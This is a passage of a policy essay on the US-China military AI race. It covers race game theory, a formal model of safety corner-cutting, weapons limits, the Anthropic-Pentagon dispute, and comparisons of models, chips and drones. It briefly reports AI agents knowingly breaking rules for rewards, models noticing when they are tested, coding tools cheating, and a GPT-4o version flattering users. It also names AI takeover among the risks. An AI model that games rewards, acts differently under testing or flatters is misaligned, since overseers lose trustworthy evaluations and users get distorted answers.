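|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 2 |

The United States should race whatever its rival does, since racing has a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoff when both sides race should be 1 rather than 2, because supporters of racing underestimate what can go wrong when both hurry.

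They list five possible catastrophes. AI with the wrong goals could take over. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Rapid changes could pile up until societies break down. People could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control, even if no AI disobeys. Technical research on making AI do what its users intend would prevent only the first. The others call for laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which take time.

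A race would also leave less time for technical safety research. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that stronger models are better to study and can do some of the safety research. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if companies assign the models to safety research, and in a close race they will want to use them to get ahead.

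Changing the 2 to a 1 does not remove the dilemma, because 1 is still more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. Their argument depends on American choices influencing Chinese ones. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but treating the numbers as exact values shows how much influence the argument requires. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 1, and holding back would be worth 3 multiplied by the chance that China also held back. Holding back would be better if the chance of China racing anyway were below two-thirds, or below one-third with the original payoff of 2.

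The dilemma disappears if a race between the two countries is worse than a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks a race could easily lead to human extinction might give racing a payoff below 0, and should then favor American restraint even if China is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but do not rely on it.

Advocates of restraint also question how much the United States would gain by winning an AI race. A small lead in AI might not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, and a rival can steal a model that it cannot build. On a five-level security scale, AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. If the winner's advantage would be small or brief, it matters less whether the United States comes first or second.

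Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of an AI race could provoke China into one. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Much of the talk of a race, they write, comes from an American technology industry that benefits from it. If that talk persuaded Beijing to race, the United States might lose, or a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, might turn into war. Both countries could also lose control of the AI they built.

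The evidence about China is only suggestive, since a government that wanted to race secretly would also avoid saying so. There is more direct evidence that AI can be hard to control. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of incidents this summer in which AI agents knowingly broke rules in pursuit of rewards, and they note that leading models can often detect when someone is testing them. They conclude that the danger is too great to ignore, but not that disaster is certain.

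### A model of a reckless race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how competitors who all want to avoid a disaster can still cause one.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

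A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

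*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it rises to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If two teams are only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Doubling *µ* instead also brings the risk to zero, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less.

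Now suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone else is. The most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and at that point the second team has no reason to try. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

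Knowledge can therefore be dangerous. For two bitter enemies with *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, a 33 percent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if each knows both. Sarah Kreps wants rivals to see more of each other's progress because she hopes to prevent wars caused by misjudgment. The result weighs against such openness, but the model does not include war.

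Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

These results assume that the first AI built determines the outcome, so only the winner's precautions matter. They also assume that safety precautions always slow development. But an AI that reliably follows instructions may be more useful to a company or an army, which would give both a selfish reason to invest in safety. The biggest limitation is that, in the model, every team is already in the race and cannot leave it, sign an agreement or steal the leader's work. The model is therefore useful for thinking about how recklessly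 competitors will behave, but it cannot show whether a country should compete.

### Cutting corners in practice

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies already behave somewhat like these teams. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they gave outside testers only days or weeks.

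Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain some of the speedup. But he argues that if they were the whole explanation, companies would also be fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and popular coding tools cheated on the problems people gave them. He adds that companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against the most capable foreign spies, but expected to build extremely powerful systems sooner.

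These examples come from commercial competition, and a military has stronger reasons to be careful, since a faulty weapon can kill people on its own side. But Hegseth's strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, which is much the same tradeoff a team in the model makes when it gives up safety for speed.

Brundage wants the United States to agree with other countries on minimum standards for human oversight and security, develop ways to check that everyone meets them, and make access to advanced chips depend on taking part. He doesn't want the country to stop building AI.

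### Whether a careful leader would be safer

The best argument against restraint is that, because AI is dangerous, the most careful country should be far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues report, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the United States could use part of its lead to slow down and make AI safe.

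The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him up to a point. If the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, a bigger lead means more safety, and parity is the most dangerous position. But leads in the model arise by chance. A country that tries to extend its lead may make its rival more hostile, and if the lead and the enmity both double, safety stays the same.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accept American terms or give up its weapons without losses that Washington would find unacceptable. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home. Above all, the government would have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Another administration might behave differently, but the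 objection still matters now because a lead only gives a country the chance to be careful.

The other strong reply is that China might not stop. If it raced while the United States held back, the first AGI could belong to a hostile and careless government. Rendall and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that countries share safety methods, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave Moscow information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without permission, because it did not want an unauthorized Soviet launch. Washington could similarly publish methods for controlling AI, even without an agreement.

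They also want it to spend more on safety research, bring Chinese experts into international meetings on the subject, and avoid provoking a race. They doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, since better algorithms will probably let people build it on ordinary hardware eventually.

Sharing safety methods would protect the United States from an accident with Chinese AI, but not from a Chinese government that kept its AI under control and used it to dominate other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to international cooperation and "perhaps" deterrence to address that danger, but deterrence would require some of the strength that supporters of keeping pace want to build.

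## The case for competing within limits

Some people who want the United States to build military AI also want it not to build certain kinds. They accept that deterring China or Russia takes strength, but they think a few kinds would make any crisis more dangerous for everyone, including the country that built them.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, two former Pentagon officials, argued in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) that the United States is in at least five AI races with China. They want it to win four of them: inventing the best models, putting AI to work in national security agencies, spreading it through the economy, and supplying the chips and data centers that other countries use. In the fifth, a race to the bottom, each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other. They want Washington to stay out of that one, partly by sharing information with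 Beijing about AI accidents.

The races on this list overlap. A military that hurries to adopt AI will be tempted to skip tests, so winning the second race could mean joining the fifth. Washington therefore needs a way to decide which projects to hurry and which to hold back.

### A rule for choosing weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz calls a situation strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so that war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. Between nuclear powers, stability depends on each being able to strike back after an attack, because a government that is sure it can do so can wait when a warning is unclear.

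This implies that the United States should field AI that helps with defense and can survive an attack, and should limit AI that rewards striking first or takes away leaders' time to think. Horowitz does not state this as a rule.

The rule depends on whether a weapon makes it more attractive to strike first, not on how autonomous it is. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, lists both the Patriot missile system and Harpy-type loitering munitions as weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets by themselves. A Patriot shoots down incoming missiles, while a Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Only the Harpy makes striking first more attractive, because destroying radars clears the way for an air attack.

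The degree of autonomy still affects how much time people have, which is a reason to set limits by degree, in line with Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's view of autonomy. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, they also distinguish deciding to start a military operation from choosing targets during it and using a weapon against one of them. Software that influences the decision to start a war could do far more harm than a drone with wide discretion in a battle that has already begun.

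### Sorting four systems

Interceptor drones pass the test most easily. They are of little use for attacking another country, and commanders who expect their fleet to survive the enemy's first salvo have less reason to fire first. But interceptors can still hit the wrong target. In 2003, Patriot missiles hit friendly forces because people trusted the system's target identification too much, and a similar error in a standoff with China could start a battle. A very good defense can also make attacking safer by weakening the victim's retaliation. Fear of this was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic missile defenses. A nationwide defense against nuclear missiles could pose that danger, though interceptors that guard one base do not.

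Autonomous attack swarms could encourage countries to strike first and make wars harder to stop. A swarm that can destroy an air force on the ground does the most damage if it strikes first, and an owner who keeps it in a few warehouses has to worry that an enemy will destroy it there. If the swarm loses its radio link, nobody can call it back, so fighting might continue after leaders have agreed to stop. Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) point out in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) that armies had this problem before they had software. Soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news traveled slowly.

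But Taiwan might want a swarm to sink an invasion fleet, which would be deterrence by denial. Short-range drones fit the rule well if they are spread over many hiding places and attack only ships inside a declared zone, while long-range drones aimed at mainland airfields do not fit it. The rule is unclear about drones that could reach the ports where an invasion fleet was assembling.

Targeting software is harder to classify because its effect depends on what its users are looking for. Finding the guns that are shelling a city helps the defender, while finding a rival's mobile nuclear launchers makes striking first more attractive. The same program may be able to do both, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it is doing. As an article in Lawfare explains, AI in general gives little evidence of how its owner plans to use it.

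Like James Fearon, Horowitz doubts that a hunt for nuclear forces would succeed. He adds that following submarines would take a huge number of quiet sensors with better batteries than exist today. A rival may still fear such a hunt, so the United States could sensibly promise not to use its software for one, but it would struggle to prove it was keeping the promise.

The limits should clearly bar AI from ordering a nuclear launch, because a malfunction could then start a nuclear war with nobody there to stop it. The case for AI in early warning is less clear. Software that recognized an attack sooner could give a president extra minutes to think, but engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and officers might trust it too much. In 1983, when a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged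 the report to be a false alarm, but an officer with a more impressive computer might not overrule it.

The two halves of the rule conflict over a "dead hand," a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. Because such a system is designed to survive an attack, leaders who trusted it could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. But it would remove human judgment from the decision to retaliate. Horowitz and Scharre admit that banning these systems could lead some governments to launch sooner.

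Horowitz expects that the governments tempted to automate their nuclear forces will mainly be those that doubt their weapons would survive an attack, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. If he is right, threatening such a country's nuclear forces could push it to automate them. This is another reason for the United States not to build tools to hunt those forces.

### Rules for encounters

Two patrols can still run into each other even when governments choose their weapons carefully. To reduce that danger, Horowitz and Scharre suggest studying confidence-building measures, though they do not endorse particular ones. Governments take these steps, alone or together, to make accidental war less likely, often without giving up any weapons.

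One idea is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft. It would follow the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers by warships and set up regular consultations. Under a modern version, governments could tell each other when they were sending autonomous vessels into disputed waters and use a hotline if something went wrong. Each navy could see whether the other's vessels followed the rules, even though it could not read their code.

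The agreement could include a "shoot-second" rule, under which no autonomous craft fires until someone fires on it. If both sides program the rule correctly, two drone boats that meet will not start a battle by themselves. A country could also announce the rule on its own. But the rule may fail if someone gains too much by breaking it. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures when they stopped merchant ships. Submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

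Governments could also mark their craft with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous each craft is, or keep the craft out of certain areas. But a navy might use false markings, and the most dangerous areas are often those that two countries claim, where staying out could look like giving up the claim.

Earlier agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite similar agreements, but their soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as agreed, which probably saved lives. The agreement on autonomous incidents was still a proposal when Horowitz wrote about it again this year.

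The United States has put more effort into a voluntary statement of principles. In 2023 it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, whose supporters agree that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. An early Pentagon report, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the number of endorsing states at forty-seven, and Horowitz puts it at sixty. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

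American enthusiasm for such statements has faded. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a new declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reported that 40 states had endorsed the document by late that month, compared with more than 60 for its 2024 predecessor. The American refusal does not withdraw support for the 2023 principles, but it gives other governments less reason to think that Washington still takes them seriously.

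### Who may set the limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a company may impose limits that the government does not want. According to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, Anthropic defended its two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, by saying that Claude could not yet be used safely for either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and that it refused. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Horowitz and Kahn note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not mean the same thing by "fully autonomous weapons" as the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems."

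The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its software. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He added that he doubted the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports connected the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

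Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch." It also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

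On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It held that the law covers such a risk even if the company means well. The lack of a kill switch did not rule out the risk, because the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion and not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

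On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make military policy. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the company may change its terms or its owners. These are reasons to buy from someone else, but they do not make an openly stated restriction sabotage. An early legal analysis in Lawfare similarly accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but found serious legal problems with the designation.

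A company's limits also bind only that company. Hours after Hegseth ordered the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that ruled out using its technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems." Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* judged that restriction weak. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

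Lasting limits would therefore have to come from the government. The Pentagon can set them in its own directive but can also remove them. Congress could write them into law, and the Senate's draft defense bill contains dozens of pages of rules on autonomous weapons and other military AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite those pages as an example of misunderstandings about autonomy already affecting policy.

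### Too slow or too weak

Supporters of keeping pace object that limits will slow American forces but not enemies who ignore them. Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. If speed wins battles, a rule against shooting first could let the enemy win with its first shot.

This objection does not apply to some limits. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches does not slow a drone battle. Testing takes time, but a military gains little from weapons that do not work. CNAS recounts that in the Second World War, Germany took money from proven weapons to develop jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. A shoot-second rule lets the enemy fire first, so it suits peacetime patrols much better than a war already under way. Sharing testing methods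 also has a drawback, since a rival that tests its weapons better will have more effective ones.

Advocates of restraint object that unenforced limits let governments keep racing while looking respectable. A country can endorse the 2023 declaration and still build almost anything. Horowitz and Scharre concede part of this, warning that a vague code of conduct could weaken the push for stricter agreements, and that a government that promotes AI ethics but then ignores them may discredit them.

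Supporters of limits can answer that refusing modest steps will not produce a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticizes "ban or bust" thinking because it may hide how much governments already agree on. This answer works well for limits that outsiders can observe, such as where drone ships sail and whether they fire first, but less well for limits on targeting software, because a rival cannot see whether anyone is complying.

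## Where the United States is ahead and where it is behind

American companies build the best general models and design the best AI chips, but the American armed forces have few cheap drones and adopt new technology slowly. Leopold Aschenbrenner was referring to models and chips when he wrote about what the United States could do with a "healthy lead." Supporters of keeping pace who warn that the country is falling behind are referring to its armed forces.

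### The most capable models

The most careful public comparison comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on problems in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by about eight months, because it did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI fits an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task to all the results, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would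 solve it more than 90 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own published tests suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some private, so developers could not prepare for those. DeepSeek scored 90 percent on a well-known science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78.

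Stanford's AI Index put the American lead over China at 2.7 percent this spring, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. A lead that looks small as a percentage can still amount to many months, because two models that both score close to full marks will always seem similar.

The choice of test matters even more for military uses. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had "all but erased" the American lead, partly because it ranked high in a test of web design and similar coding. Five days later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32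 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, so it could already threaten a small company with weak defenses.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October. By early December, it trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

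Over a longer period, the lag looks steadier. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Even this estimate depends on the method. A Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one, so an analyst can measure the lag from the American model just above or just below it, or draw a trend line for each country and measure the distance between them. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines because measuring from a single model overstates or understates the gap.

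Some Chinese progress also comes from the United States. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts credit the companies' efficiency too. A December essay, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), argues that Washington should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and smuggled chips, they would slow down too, and the United States could hold back without losing much of its lead, but if they rely mostly on their own efficiency, they would soon catch up.

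### Chips and computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That would be about 12 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

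Huawei cannot easily make up the difference, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei this year and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow over the same period, from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power of Nvidia's output at roughly 200 times Huawei's now, and it would still be about 100 times as large in 2028.

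Washington could shrink this lead faster than Huawei can by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029.

Large data centers matter for training models and running many copies of them, as in a cyber campaign, but much less for drones, which carry small processors. Steckler notes that both Russia and Ukraine use Nvidia's Jetson chips, which Russia gets through gray markets. Drones also need many older, cheaper chips for flight control and radio, and China is on track to control the world market for those.

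### Drones and their parts

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023 and at least 4 million in 2025, while the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year. In July Ukraine raised its plan for 2026 to 10 million, according to TechRadar, though independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million. The Ukrainian General Staff says Russia plans more than 7 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

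China's military drone output is harder to estimate. TechRadar reports that 20 million drones a year would exceed the current output of China and Russia combined. If Russia meets its plan, China's output would be below 13 million.

| Country | Drones a year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 5 to 10 million (2026) | Military drones, from analysts' estimates to the official plan |
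| Russia | More than 7 million (2026) | Planned first-person-view drones, according to Ukraine |
| China | Fewer than 13 million | What remains of the combined figure |
| United States | About 100,000 | Combat drones |

Even the lowest estimate for Ukraine is 50 times the American figure. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the American problem because most of these short-range drones would be of little use in the Pacific.

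Dependence on Chinese parts is a more serious weakness, because China could cut off the supply in a war. Chinese companies make 90 percent of the commercial drones sold in the United States and over 80 percent of those sold worldwide. American manufacturers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and even some drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors. American law restricts the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told reporters that the restriction makes building a drone "literally 100 times more expensive." American labor is also expensive. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of a comparable American wage.

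The United States can still sometimes field new weapons quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Nobody knows yet whether such a small company can produce it in large numbers.

Paul Scharre (2026) argues from the war with Iran that the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. He is clearly right about drones, but his claim is too strong for the best general AI models, where the United States leads by several months. That lead is still much shorter than the one it had in stealth.

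### Experience of drone warfare

According to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, about one for every five drones it built that year. Units report malfunctions directly to manufacturers, which has cut redesign time from months to weeks. Russia has learned many of the same lessons from the war.

American forces have nothing comparable. Soldiers in Ukraine say a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while the US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks. Early American drones did badly in Ukraine because their makers had not prepared them for heavy jamming. Some American companies, including Eric Schmidt's, have since improved their products by testing them at the front. Schmidt's drones have flown thousands of missions there.

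The United States can learn from Ukraine without fighting a similar war, though it has not always wanted to. The Pentagon turned down a Ukrainian offer of help against Iranian drones, then asked for that help once the war with Iran had begun. China has less experience to draw on because it has not fought a major war since 1979, but it can study the same videos of the fighting in Ukraine, and it sells parts to both sides there.

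### From the laboratory to the field

A military benefits from an invention only if its units can use it. Steckler sorts the obstacles to American adoption of autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

The technical problems come largely from size, because a small drone cannot carry a powerful computer. The best object-recognition software performs about 30 percent worse on the hardware a small drone can carry than in the laboratory. AI guidance has still raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These limits do not explain an American lag, because China and Russia face them too.

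Military culture also helps explain why the United States is behind in some areas. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units stopped taking them to war. But the program lasted until 2025 because the Army rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report problems. In 2021, for example, the Army named one squadron its top aviation battalion partly for its dedication to the pairing.

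Bureaucracy hampered Replicator, a program that the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The program had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. The money came through the military services, so a committee of their officers chose the drones. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition. Congress can also add delays. It has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an aging surveillance drone.

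Testing also takes years. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has approved some drones in two weeks, but its soldiers can discard a cheap drone that fails, while a large autonomous aircraft that fails near friendly troops may kill them. Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to expand its testing staff, and he criticizes the Pentagon's 2025 order to cut the testing office by nearly 74 percent.

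Poor preparation can also keep new software out of use. During the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI update because he was unsure how the system would behave in combat. Human oversight slows operations. Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler would still keep people responsible for decisions that put civilians at risk.

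He expects a war with China to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles. Expanding production would be harder, because the country cannot create a supply of batteries, rare earths and older chips in a few weeks. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and it still lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy.

The American lead in models is therefore likely to show up first in headquarters software, which needs no new factories. A government official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Steckler points out that the strikes did not bring strategic success. A better model helps a headquarters choose targets faster,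 but the government still has to judge which war aims bombing can achieve.

Steckler studied only the American side. He believes that China has invested more in spreading new technology through its economy and armed forces, but Chinese officers may well have their own equivalents of the Shadow. There is strong evidence that the United States adopts drones more slowly than Ukraine, but little evidence that it adopts them more slowly than China.

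### The missile gap

American officials have been badly wrong about a military gap before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his presidential campaign that year.

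By September 1961 the agencies had better evidence and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961, reprinted by the State Department). Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. The Soviets had actually deployed four of their first intercontinental missiles, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

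American analysts knew that the Soviet missile worked, and they assumed that Moscow would build it in large numbers. But the missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. Soviet secrecy hid this decision, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts suggested the opposite. The analysts also reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence for launch sites did not prove there were none, so finding no sites could not correct their estimate.

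The analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. The military services tended to disagree in predictable ways. The Air Force, which ran the American missile force and wanted to expand it, often gave high estimates. In an earlier round of forecasts, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Army and Navy chose the lowest of three projections.

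Satellites settled the question. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961.

The mistake was to treat a successful test as a deployed force. Someone who infers China's military strength from a new Chinese AI model, or America's from an American one, makes the same mistake.

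### Why AI is harder to count

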